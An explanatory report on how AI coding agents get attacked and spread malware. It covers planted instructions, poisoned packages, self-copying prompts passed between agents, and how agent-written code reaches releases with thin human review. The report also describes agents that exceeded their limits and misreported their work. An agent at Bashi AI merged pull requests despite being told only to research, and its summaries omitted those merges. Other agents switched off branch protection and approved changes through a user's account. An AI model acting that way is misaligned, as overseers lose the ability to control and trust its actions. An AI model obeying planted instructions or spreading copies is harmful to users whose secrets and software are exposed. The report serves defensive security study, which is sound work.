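A separate test by Pandex gives a rough idea of how often agents run a planted package. The researchers asked agents to build and run a small project using a vendor's documentation, without mentioning llms.txt or providing a link. Two OpenAI models, which Tom's Hardware calls GPT-5 Luna and Sol, ran the planted package at least 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, on a medium setting, ran it 30% of the time. Tom's Hardware says the more autonomous frontier models were more likely to run it. The published figures don't establish this, because they compare models from different companies and Opus 4.8 is also a recent and capable model.

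Schneier predicts that attackers will exploit such mistakes, and in at least one case somebody already has. According to *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026), a report in the Russian security magazine Хакер, the llms.txt file of Clerk, which provides login systems, contained a command whose name was unregistered on npm until an unknown person registered it and uploaded malware.

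Clerk corrected the file after the researchers' warning. It explained that the command was harmless for anyone who had installed the program from Clerk's own package, but could otherwise have fetched the malware. The command used npx, which runs a program already in the project if it finds one, and otherwise downloads a package of that name from npm. A Clerk developer who tested the instruction on a machine with the right package would have seen it work. There is no public account of a victim.

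The agent copied the name in Clerk's file correctly, so a model that never invents package names would have been equally exposed. Clerk published the instruction by mistake, whereas in prompt injection an attacker writes it. The mistake became dangerous when someone claimed the name. Similar mistakes might also cause some of the invented names that Churilov measured. He suggests that when tutorials and documentation use a wrong or informal name, every model trained on them learns the same error.

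Attackers sometimes write the instructions themselves. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that a file found on a company's computer contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious npm package.

### Packages promoted to coding agents

In the remaining route, the attacker publishes a working package with documentation that appeals to an agent, so the attack doesn't depend on a mistake in a name. The security company ReversingLabs believes it has found a campaign of this kind, which it calls PromptMink. In *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, its researcher Pezo (2026) attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

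The attackers published two kinds of package. The bait packages offered useful functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code, but they listed a malicious package among many popular dependencies. The malicious package stole passwords and keys from files on the machine, and later versions could copy whole projects. npm removed one malicious package on 7 October 2025. That day, the attackers published the same code under another name and made it a dependency of the bait packages, which kept whatever reputation they had built up.

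On 28 February 2026, a change to an open-source cryptocurrency trading program added one of the bait packages as a dependency, which brought in the malicious one. The record of the change lists Claude Opus as co-author. The Hacker News' *New wave of DPRK attacks uses AI* (2026) repeats these findings from a report that ReversingLabs shared with it, so it doesn't independently confirm them. But the change is specific and dated, and the researchers inspected the code history that contains it, so there is no obvious reason to doubt it.

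It is less certain that Claude chose the package. A co-author line shows that the model helped make the change, but the developer may have named the package in the request. The headline of Pezo's report goes somewhat beyond this evidence. Pezo says the dependency gave the attackers access to users' wallets, but he doesn't report that anyone lost money.

In the only other known case, an AI agent called Zora wrote in January 2026 on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, that it had used the same bait package to create a cryptocurrency token. It said the package had a function it needed. If that account is accurate, it is better evidence than the co-author line that an agent chose the package itself.

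Pezo suggests that coding agents "might have been" the attackers' real targets, because the attackers published so many packages and wrote documentation boasting of how well each one worked. Such documentation attracts people too. But elsewhere in the same report he claims that the group's packages have fooled coding agents more successfully than people. Two cases can't support that comparison, particularly without a count of the human developers who installed the same packages.

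Even so, Pezo identifies a real advantage of targeting coding agents. A fraudster can rent the same model the agent uses, give it a typical request, and rewrite the documentation until the model recommends the package, whereas a fraudster targeting programmers has to wait and see whether they fall for it.

The bait package existed under its correct name and did what it promised, so looking it up would not have helped the trading program's developer. The malicious code was in one of the bait package's dependencies, which neither the developer nor Claude needed to mention. To find it, someone would have had to examine everything that the bait package installed, and do so again whenever the attackers released a new version. ReversingLabs sells this kind of scanning and recommends it in its report.

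## Can malicious instructions or code copy themselves from one coding agent to another?

Malicious instructions and code can both copy themselves from one coding agent to another in laboratory tests. Researchers have passed a malicious instruction through five coding agents in a row, and have seen malicious code keep spreading through a shared library after they removed every copy they had planted. It is much less certain that either would spread far in the repositories that programmers share.

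The bait package promoted to coding agents could reach only the projects that its publishers persuaded to install it. An instruction that copies itself can spread beyond the first victim without further effort from the attacker. Suppose a stranger contributes a file containing an instruction for AI agents to the body mass index calculator's repository. The owner asks an agent to check the program, and the agent reads the file and treats the instruction as part of the job. As instructed, it does something harmful, such as sending a password to an outside address, and then copies the instruction into a second file. A week later a colleague's agent, which has no memory of the first agent's work, reads the second file and does the same.

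A classic virus, by contrast, carries its copying routine as executable code, which the computer runs exactly as written. (Wang and colleagues asked agents to write this kind of self-replicating code.) An instruction in a text file does nothing unless a model reads and obeys it, and a model, unlike a processor, can refuse. Whether the instruction spreads therefore depends on the model's training and the agent's other instructions.

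Text instructions have some advantages for an attacker, though. They can sit in any file an agent might read, including documentation that no computer executes. Each agent may also reword them, so a scanner that looks for one exact phrase can miss the next copy. But rewording can weaken the instructions, which isn't a problem for a virus that copies itself byte for byte.

Self-replicating prompts predate today's coding agents. In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated Morris II, which spread between AI email assistants. According to *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), it spread when an assistant forwarded a poisoned email and stopped once the assistant no longer retrieved that email from its store of messages. Such a prompt can last longer in a coding agent's project files, which stay in place until somebody changes them.

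### The first infection

Before anything can spread, one agent has to act on a poisoned repository, and how likely that is depends heavily on what the user asks for. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted data-stealing code in copies of 20 real open-source projects, then gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary jobs to do in them. Their benchmark, CIPR, combines four tasks, four ways of wording the request and three sets of standing instructions. With two versions of the payload in each of the 20 projects, that makes 1,920 trials. An attack counted as successful if a planted secret reached the researchers' server.

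The attack succeeded 45.5% of the time when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, 24.9% for installing and building the project, 14.8% for adding a feature, and 8.6% for fixing a bug. The average over the four tasks was about 23%. The rate for running tests was more than five times the rate for fixing a bug, although the paper's summary gives the difference as 4.5-fold, which does not match these rates.

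Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent treats test files as part of the project's infrastructure and doesn't inspect them. The agent also warned users less often when running tests than when installing a project. Bug fixing involves reading and editing selected files, so the agent is less likely to run the poisoned one. Much of this doesn't require the model to follow malicious instructions, because the payload was code in a test or set-up file. It would presumably have run just as well for a person who started the tests by hand.

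The wording of requests had a smaller effect. Very short, underspecified requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by 29%, which would lower a rate of 23% to about 18%. Requests full of typing errors had no clear effect. The overall effect of wording was only just statistically significant. The true effect may be smaller, because the researchers picked these styles for having differed most from the baseline in a trial run on part of the same benchmark.

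Standing security rules led the agent to warn users more often but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. Running tests still had the highest attack success rate and the fewest warnings with GPT-5.5, with another agent called OpenCode, and with Claude Code using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Other benchmarks test the same kind of attack. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) automated the poisoning with a tool called TrojanForge and collected 384 repositories in which the poisoning had worked. The tool's average success rate exceeded 60%, but it retries after a failure, so that rate applies to a persistent attacker. IssueTrojanBench, described briefly in *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), places malicious instructions in issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's page. An outsider can usually post an issue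 on a public project without having permission to change its files.

None of these figures measures a rate of spread. In CIPR, the payload only sent out a secret. For the infection to spread, the agent must also leave a working copy of the payload where another agent will find it.

### Five hops through files

Fu and colleagues tested the complete loop. Their attacker controls a service that the victim's agent has to use, such as the server behind an app, and puts malicious instructions in the service's error messages. When the agent sends a request, it gets back an error with what appears to be advice on fixing it. The agents carried out the attacker's instruction in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%) across five models.

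In the test of onward spread, the first agent received an instruction to collect its machine's network address, send it to a mock server, and create a new test interface containing an equivalent instruction. A fresh agent then ran that interface, received the instruction, and was supposed to do the same for the next agent. The agents shared only the new file, with no common conversation history or memory. A hop counted as a success only if the agent sent the address (a fake one) and left a copy of the instruction that could affect the next agent. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral's Codestral-2508 each completed all five hops.

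Fu and colleagues rightly present this as proof that such a chain is possible, not as an estimate of how often a hop succeeds. A model that passed the instruction on only 55% of the time would still complete a five-hop chain about once in twenty attempts, so one completed chain could come from a model that often fails to pass the instruction on.

The choice of payload also helped. Collecting a network address was among the easiest of the ten attacks in the main experiment and succeeded in every trial with every model, while adding an attacker's key for remote login succeeded in 80.3% of trials. A chain carrying the login key payload would probably have broken more often, but nobody tested one.

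The position of the copy mattered even more than its content. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave two models the same malicious text in three places and made sure the agent read it each time. In a documentation file, the text worked in 4 of 45 trials (9%) with GPT-5.4-mini and 1 of 45 (2%) with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a log of past errors, it worked 36% and 58% of the time, respectively. When the agent received it as an error message in response to something it had just done, it worked in 42 and 44 of the 45 trials (93% and 98%).

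So an instruction in a project's documentation would usually spread no further, even if every agent read it. The five-hop chain kept going because each agent put its copy in something that the next agent would run. In a real repository, a self-copying instruction would keep spreading only if, at every hop, the next user happened to request a job that involved running the right file.

Attacks succeeded less often against finished products than against the bare research agent used in the main experiment. With the same models, the success rate fell from 84.7% to 61.3% in Codex and from 98.0% to 58.7% in Claude Code. Both products blocked some attacks completely, but attacks that collected the network address still worked every time. All the projects were versions of one small to-do application, and Fu and colleagues do not claim that the rates would be the same in production.

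### Code that agents copy from examples

An agent can also spread malicious code without being instructed to. Some agents keep a library of skills, small programs that an agent wrote for one task and saved for later ones. When a new task arrives, the agent looks up the most similar skills, reads them, and writes a new one on the same pattern. If an example contains malicious code, the agent may copy that along with the useful parts. The new skill then goes into the library, where it can serve as an example for later skills.

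*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi et al., 2026) planted eight malicious skills in a library of 232 harmless ones and gave agents 153 tasks based on real GitHub issues. With plain malicious skills, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a malicious skill of its own in 17 of the 153 tasks (11.1%). When the planted skills were redesigned to encourage copying, this rose to 64 tasks (41.8%). The five other models tested on the redesigned skills had lower rates, the lowest being 20.3%. With only one planted skill, the rate for DeepSeek's model was 19.6%.

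Most copies were working malware that ran and contacted the researchers' mock server, at rates within a few percentage points of the copying rates. This check is useful because the copying measure seems to include some harmless imitation. When the researchers tailored the planted skills to one kind of testing task, the copying rate for the model Qwen3-Coder-Next reached 86.7%. But the rate was 46.7% on the same tasks with a control library, which they describe as having neither the payload nor the additions that encourage copying. The 40-point difference is a better measure of the attack than the 86.7% rate, but it comes from only 15 tasks.

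The researchers then tested whether removing the attacker's skills would end the infection. They ran the tasks for five more rounds, each time replacing half of the library with skills the agents had just written. After the first round, they removed all the skills they had planted. The infection rate still rose to 68% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. It rose slightly to 29.4% with Google's Gemma 4, held steady with Mistral's Devstral, and declined slowly with OpenAI's GPT-OSS. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7, it collapsed immediately.

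DeepSeek's collapse is surprising, since that model had copied the malicious code most readily, but the code's spread also depends on whether the agent retrieves the copies later. Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's new skills were so specific to their original tasks that the agent no longer retrieved them for later ones. Qwen's skills were more general, and the agent kept retrieving them.

The usual response to malware in a registry is to delete the component. In this experiment, deleting the attacker's original left behind renamed copies that the user's own agent had written. The risk is narrower than the rates suggest, however, because the set-up asked the agent to write and save a reusable tool for every task. An agent that only edits the calculator's source code and keeps no library of tools would not enter this loop. The researchers had also selected tasks that suited the attack;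 over all 500 tasks in the collection, DeepSeek's rate was 25.8%.

### Agents that persuade other agents

Zhang and colleagues studied a different kind of agent, OpenClaw, which people run on their own machines and control through chat applications. It keeps its standing instructions in files that it can edit and that it reads every time it starts. The AgentWorm attack gets one agent to persuade another, in a shared chat, to add a malicious instruction to its instruction files. The second agent then runs the payload every time it starts and passes the instruction to other agents it encounters.

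In 63% of 2,250 trials with five models, the victim agent saved the malicious instruction, ran the payload after a restart, and then passed the instruction on when given a harmless message. The success rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. Repeating a request helped the attacker. DeepSeek-V3.2 complied 54% of the time on the first attempt and 78% within three attempts.

Agents never removed the instruction on their own once they had saved it. In all 90 trials, the text was still there after five restarts, so a user who noticed something wrong could not have removed it by restarting the agent.

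These were not coding agents working on a shared repository, so the rates do not transfer directly. But many coding agents also read a startup file of standing instructions when they open a project. If malicious instructions are copied into that file, every later agent that loads it will read them, whatever its task.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, measured how much storing the copy in a startup file helps it spread. They set up chains in which an infected agent exchanged messages with a clean one, then lost its memory of the conversation and kept only its files. Agents that had put the copy in their startup file infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for those that had put it in an ordinary file. The lower rate was mostly because agents ignored the ordinary file when they restarted and never mentioned it.

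One of their payloads was an instruction to create a text file advertising a made-up cryptocurrency and then ask the next agent to do the same. It spread steadily along the chain on Claude Haiku 4.5, the model the researchers had developed it against. Another payload, which deleted users' files, also spread, but the researchers needed a different method to find a version that worked.

In another experiment, teams of six agents worked on a shared coding project, where the infection spread ideas such as the supremacy of AI over humans. Some infected Gemini 3 Flash agents wrote small programs that inserted the message into every file in the folder. These programs begin to resemble a classic virus because, although a model wrote them, the computer can run them without one.

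### Refusals and warnings

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to take part in any of the chains. Even an agent that began with the malicious text in its startup file deleted it and warned the other agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues could not develop a version that worked on this model, even when the action it spread was harmless. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also refused in most cases, but complied more often when its startup file contained no real instructions.

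Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Sonnet 4.6. They also report unflattering results for Anthropic's smaller model, Haiku 4.5, and have published their code and transcripts, so there is no particular reason to distrust the comparison. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5, so the comparison does not show that advanced models are immune in general.

In these chains, the text openly asked to be copied from agent to agent, and Sonnet 4.6 recognised it as a worm and refused. An error message that recommends a repair, or an example program with malicious code in the middle, is less obviously meant to spread. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, obeyed such error messages almost every time in CARI, and Sonnet 4.6 was still most exposed in CIPR when a user asked it to run the tests. Nobody has published a CARI chain or an EVOMAL library test with Sonnet 4.6, so we don't know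 whether it would refuse those.

Warnings gave very mixed results, but two that named the attacker's trick worked well. In *Mind Viruses*, adding a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to the startup file made agents almost completely immune, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the text. In EVOMAL, the main infection rates fell to 1.8% or less when the agent was given four lines telling it not to reproduce the material that encouraged copying.

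A general warning was far less effective in CARI. When Fu and colleagues told agents that error messages might be unsafe, the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. A strict list of forbidden actions reduced these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable harmless tasks. Developers would probably remove the list if it kept their agent from completing most legitimate tasks.

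In AgentWorm, the most specific warning available from OpenClaw users reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. By the second stage of the attack, the malicious instruction was in the agent's own settings alongside the warning, and the model often treated the two as equally authoritative. Preventing the agent from running unapproved commands stopped the payload but not the copying, so the agent could still spread the instruction without showing signs of infection. The attack failed completely only when the agent worked in an isolated container that discarded its changes to the startup file. None of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could read had that isolation turned on.

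### The arithmetic of spread

A hop succeeds when an agent obeys the copy it reads and leaves a working copy for another agent. If every hop succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, a chain of H hops succeeds with probability p^H, so a single chain will eventually break unless p is exactly 1. For example, if p is 0.85, the probability of completing five hops is 0.44, and the probability of completing ten is 0.20.

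Zhang and colleagues measured how often each hop succeeded in 90 chains of up to five hops, apparently using MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant model in their study. The last column of the table shows their figures raised to the fifth power.

| How the copy travels | Success per hop | Five hops in a row (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| As a malicious skill from a marketplace | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| As a link to a web page | 0.86 | 0.47 |
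| In a message the infected agent writes | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Small differences at each hop become large over a chain of agents. The skill and the web page stay the same however many agents pass them on, but each model rewrites a message in its own words, and the researchers saw orders turn into suggestions and details become vague.

Several agents can read the same repository file, so an infection can also branch. If k new agents read each copy and each has a probability p of being infected, each copy causes kp new infections on average. The expected number of new infections in round H is then (kp)^H, which grows only if kp exceeds 1. With illustrative values of 0.85 for p and 3 for k, kp is 2.55 and the fifth round would produce about 108 new infections. With only one reader per copy, kp is 0.85 and the infection dies out.

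These are averages, so an infection can still die out early by chance when kp is above 1. If k is 3 and p is 0.425, kp is about 1.28, but there is a 19% chance (0.575³) that all three readers of the first copy will resist it, ending the outbreak immediately.

The count k should also cover the whole life of a copy, not just a day or a single round. Zhang and colleagues model infected agents that contact others in every round until somebody cleans them up. If operators clean only 5% of infected agents per round, each infection lasts about twenty rounds, and even a slow spreader can infect a dozen others in that time. In the model, if operators clean half the infected agents each round, the infection dies out with one contact per round but persists with two or more.

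The projection that AgentWorm could infect most of 40,000 OpenClaw agents within about eight rounds assumes five contacts per agent per round. At the success rate of 0.84 measured with MiniMax, each infected agent would infect 4.2 others per round. The experiments did not measure the contact rate, so the projection depends on a guess. It also assumes that every agent uses the same model.

The calculation can give a wrong prediction even when researchers measure the inputs. Wu and colleagues used a more detailed version, which multiplies the chance of copying by the number of times later tasks retrieve the copy and by the share of copies that stay in the library. It predicted that the infection would sustain itself with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the infection collapsed. They attribute the collapse to competition between copies of the same skill. Each task retrieved only five skills, so ten similar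 copies were not retrieved ten times as often as one.

### From laboratory chains to real repositories

The laboratory chains left out most of what would interrupt an infection in a shared project. Every agent in a CARI chain used the same model and ran the file containing the copy, and nobody looked at the file between agents. The next table adds some of these interruptions one at a time. Its inputs are all illustrative because no study has measured them in real repositories.

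| Assumptions | p | k | New infections per copy (kp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent is as compliant as in the laboratory | 0.85 | 3 | 2.55 |
| Half the agents use a model that refuses | 0.425 | 3 | 1.28 |
| Reviewers also stop 40% of the copies | 0.255 | 3 | 0.77 |
| The same, but the file is in a popular template | 0.255 | 10 | 2.55 |

In the third row, one infection would lead to about four in total, including the first, before the outbreak ended. Neither precaution is especially strong, but together they are enough to end the outbreak. In the fourth row, each copy has more readers, which cancels the effect of both precautions. An average for k can therefore be misleading. Most repositories have few users, so most copies would not spread further, but a copy in a template that thousands of people use to start new projects could cause a serious outbreak by itself.

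Differences between models do most to limit spread between organisations, because a single company may give all its programmers the same agent and model. An instruction that works on one programmer's agent will then work on nearly all of them. But using a mixture of models does not guarantee safety, since the payloads that Papadopoulos and colleagues developed on Claude Haiku 4.5 usually also worked on Gemini 3 Flash.

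Human review helps when a copy can reach other people only through a pull request. A reviewer who reads a file containing instructions for AI agents to copy it should find it strange, but reviewers do not always read every line of test code. Review also comes too late to protect the machine where the agent first wrote the file, because the same user's next agent session can read the copy there before anyone has proposed merging it.

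Deleting a file reduces the number of agents that read it, as long as someone also deletes the later copies. Routinely replacing files is not a substitute for deliberately removing the infected ones. In one EVOMAL test with DeepSeek's model, replacing a quarter of the library each round kept the infection at its starting level, but replacing three quarters raised it to 60.1% after five rounds. The replacements came from the infected agents' own output, so replacing more files produced more copies.

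Real agents also have other work to do, and in *Mind Viruses*, agents with a coding task were less likely to pass the infection on, mostly because they focused on the task and forgot about the infection. When Papadopoulos and colleagues moved the experiment to an imitation social network, where other posts competed for attention, their usual method produced nothing that spread successfully. They got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding a conventional program that overwrote the victim's startup file. They also searched Moltbook, a real discussion site for AI agents, and found several attempts at self-spreading messages but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

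Zhang and colleagues likewise expect AgentWorm to spread more slowly outside the laboratory, because people may notice the requests and other messages would dilute them. This seems right for instructions that spread only if a model follows them at every step. It is less reassuring for a worm that carries its own copying code and uses stolen publishing accounts, since that worm can spread without a model following instructions.

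## How does an agent's output become software that people run?

A payload in a coding agent's working folder normally has to be included in a software release before it can reach strangers. A careful company checks code several times before a release, but some checks only confirm that an earlier step took place, and an agent with its user's credentials can often carry out that step itself.

### From the working folder to the merge

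Suppose a company sells the body mass index calculator and asks an agent to add a button that exports past results. The agent adds the button and also a payload that will start opening an advertising page a month later.

No one has to inspect the change while it is in the working folder. The programmer can read each edit, but an unattended agent doesn't wait for that, and the programmer may rely on its closing summary, which mentions only an export button. Such summaries can leave out important actions. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes an agent at Bashi AI, the London start-up where Manji is technical lead, that merged two pull requests despite instructions to do research and take no action. The team found out from a routine query, not from the agent's report.

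Manji studied 786 pull requests merged at Bashi AI over twelve weeks in 2026 and linked 84% of them to agents. The case is unusually well documented because he compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of agent sessions. The company has only three engineers, so its rates may not hold at other companies.

The next step is testing. The tests check only the behaviour that the programmer expects, so they miss a payload that waits a month before running. The agent may also have written the tests.

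Shared projects usually run the tests again on a server. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that, by default, a person must approve these automated jobs before they run on the Copilot agent's changes, because the jobs may have access to passwords and tokens. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this requirement to save time.

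Even a required test helps only if the tool that merges the code reads the result correctly. On 1 October, with GitHub's own enforcement switched off, a script at Bashi AI read a summary status instead of the required test's result. It recorded four merges as passing, although the test had failed for three of them and had not started for the fourth.

The agent then opens a pull request and writes its description. A reviewer can inspect every changed line but accepts the account name without checking who prepared the change. Bashi AI's agents acted through their users' accounts, and one of its engineers gave a score of only 2 out of 5 for knowing whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a change.

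GitHub can require an approval from an account other than the author's. From 3 October, all 263 merges into Bashi AI's main branch, excluding automated dependency updates, had such an approval and a passing test. But for 71 of them (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. In 57 of those cases, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work.

Manji made some of the decisions on those 71 changes himself and left others to agents, but he kept no record of which were which. GitHub's record looks the same in both cases, so an auditor can't use it to confirm that a second person examined the code.

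Some companies openly let an AI reviewer approve changes. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot's approvals count towards the required number of approvals, though the setting is off by default. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests from bots, including its own cloud agent. Cloudflare reports that its internal AI reviewers approve code they find clean and block merges when they find serious problems. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company's AI reviewer comments on nearly every internal pull request but leaves approval to a person.

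Merging adds the change to the branch from which the company builds its product. GitHub's branch protection checks that the approval and the test result exist, but an agent with administrator rights can switch that protection off. On 29 September, a script at Bashi AI set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the rule ten seconds later. Agents switched off enforcement for further merges over the next two days, under a recorded emergency procedure. Manji found no suspensions of the approval or test rules after 3 October, and the main branch's protection worked as designed from then on.

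### From the merge to users' machines

The build server can detect code that doesn't compile, but it otherwise builds the merged source without checking it. Some companies then deploy automatically. At Bashi AI, anything pushed to the production branch goes live without further approval, and 43 of the 71 merges in question had reached production by the end of the study.

A company needs a credential to publish a desktop program or a package. The store or registry checks the credential and may scan the file. An unattended agent that holds the credential can publish without a person's approval unless the registry requires it, as npm plans to do for some tokens.

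Many publishers also sign their releases digitally. The signature lets a user's machine confirm that the file came from the holder of the publisher's key and that nobody altered it after signing. It doesn't protect against the calculator's payload, because the payload was already in the file when the company signed it.

Finally, the user's copy of the calculator looks for a new version, checks the signature and installs the update, often without asking the user, who decided to trust the company when installing the first version. Companies sometimes send an update to a small share of users first, which is a good way to find crashes but would not reveal a payload that does nothing for a month. Turning off automatic updates is a poor remedy because they also deliver security fixes.

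### Applications without a second reader

A non-programmer can skip most of these steps. Pichai (2026) wrote in *Cloud Next '26*, a post promoting Google's agent platform, that "every employee in every organization can become a builder". Suppose a dietitian asks an agent to build a calculator and put it online. The agent writes the program, chooses the packages and deploys everything to a hosting service in one session. The dietitian tries one weight and height, sees the right answer, and sends the link to patients.

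This version has no pull request and no second account, and the agent probably wrote any tests itself. The hosting service may scan for known malware, and a patient's browser may warn about a known scam address, but nobody has to read the code. The patients don't install updates either, because the website sends its current code each time they load it.

The dietitian's calculator goes through fewer checks than the company's version, so it is more likely to contain an unnoticed payload. But it can harm fewer people, because it has perhaps a hundred users and no other software depends on it, while the company's version reaches far more machines.

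A company can also work much like the dietitian for a while. In Bashi AI's first ten weeks, 264 of 391 merges had no prior approval from a second account.

### How much code do agents write?

Pichai wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of new code at Google and engineers approve it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* puts the share at 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

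Both companies sell coding tools and report their own figures, which outsiders can't check. The figures also may not measure the same thing. Anthropic counts the lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude, and considers this a conservative measure. Pichai doesn't define "AI-generated", so Google's figure might include lines that a programmer accepted from autocomplete. He also doesn't say how closely engineers read the code they approve.

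In January, Fortune (2026) reported that AI wrote a smaller share of code elsewhere. Microsoft put its share at about 30% in April 2025, and a study in *Science* found that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions on GitHub in the United States. These shares have probably risen since.

The total amount of code may matter more to reviewers than the share that AI writes. Anthropic reports that GitHub received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025, but 275 million a week by mid-2026. Many of these commits belong to projects that only their creators will ever run. Even so, Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck in its own work.

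### Who reads the changes?

The most detailed evidence on review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests with AI. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times the early-2025 level by the end of the study. About 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

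The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied more on automated review to keep up.

| Share of pull requests with | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 | 68 |
| A human review with a written comment | 39 | 21 |
| An automated AI review | 19 | 84 |

The number of pull requests without human review grew by more than the percentages suggest, because the total number of pull requests also grew. At the start, 11 of every 100 had no human review. If the percentages and the growth figure have roughly the same starting point, there were later 310 pull requests for every original 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many as at the start.

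Reviewers don't seem to have checked AI-written code less carefully than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-labelled ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and drew about 9% more human comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. The problem at He and colleagues' company therefore seems to be mainly the volume of code to review.

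In shared repositories, too, people review only some of agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agent-written pull requests had a recorded review, but agents were the only reviewers for 58% of those. This means only about 30% of all agent-written pull requests had a recorded review involving a person. The real share could be higher, because some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

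Merged changes show the same pattern. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged agent pull requests, 79% of which had no visible feedback exchange or reviewer edits. People visibly intervened in 29 of 49 Copilot pull requests but only one of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Codex users may make corrections before opening the pull request, and GitHub would have no record of those.

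Maintainers can be stricter when they know that an agent is involved. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that, among pull requests meant to make software faster, someone other than the author approved 35% of those from agents and 53% of those from humans. Among those without such approval, 12% of the agents' and 61% of the humans' were merged, a gap that arose mostly because humans merged their own work. In one project, the same deletion was merged under a human author's name but stalled under a bot's. An agent that works through a programmer's account may therefore face less resistance than one with its own account.

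An approval is also weak evidence of how much the reviewer read. One Bashi AI engineer told Manji that he or she usually read a good part of a change but left line-by-line reading to agents. Both engineers found review most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data. Such tests are a good way to find an incorrect export file, but they would reveal the delayed advertisement only if the reviewer happened to trigger it.

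### Why a flat revert rate doesn't show that review catches payloads

Quality measures at the company He and colleagues studied stayed fairly steady despite the thinner human review. The merge rate drifted from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat, and reverts (pull requests that undo earlier changes) fell slightly as a share of the total. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects and incidents.

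These measures are even less informative about hidden payloads. Developers revert a change when they notice something wrong with it. The calculator's export button works, so nobody has a reason to remove it, and the payload stays in the product without affecting the revert rate. A payload that reviewers catch doesn't affect the rate either, because it never gets merged. One would therefore expect a flat rate whether review caught every payload, caught none, or had none to catch.

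Payloads may also be too rare to noticeably affect the revert rate. If one merged change in a thousand contained a payload, and developers found and reverted all such changes, the rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. Ordinary variation could easily hide that increase, since developers also revert changes for other reasons, such as a redesign (*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, 2026).

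The share of pull requests that are reverted can fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that, at the levels of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer had grown 1.4-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold. A steady merge rate isn't reassuring either, because lenient reviewers will merge bad changes along with good ones.

### A worked estimate of harmful releases

Payloads can get through even when both review and scanning work fairly well, as a simple calculation shows. The inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real values for payloads in agent-written code.

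Suppose agents produce 10,000 changes, each of which would go out in its own release, and 0.1% of them contain a payload. That makes 10 harmful changes. Review catches 80% of these and leaves 2. An automated scan catches half of the rest, so one harmful release reaches users:

10,000 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 1

This is an average. If each change independently has the same small chance of being harmful and getting through, there is a 37% chance of no harmful release and a 26% chance of two or more.

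The next table uses some different assumptions. Its third and fourth rows use the 68% human review coverage and the 3.1-fold growth from He and colleagues' study. These rows also assume that payloads are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed changes, and that automated reviewers catch none of them.

| Assumptions | Harmful changes | Left after review | Harmful releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 2 | 1 |
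| The scan finds only payloads that reviewers also find | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| People review only 68% of changes | 10 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| The same, with 3.1 times as many changes | 31 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| No review or scan | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The second row matters whenever a company knows how well each check works separately but not how well they work together. A scanner that catches half of all payloads might catch only the obvious half, which reviewers would have found anyway. In that case, the scan adds nothing and two harmful releases get through.

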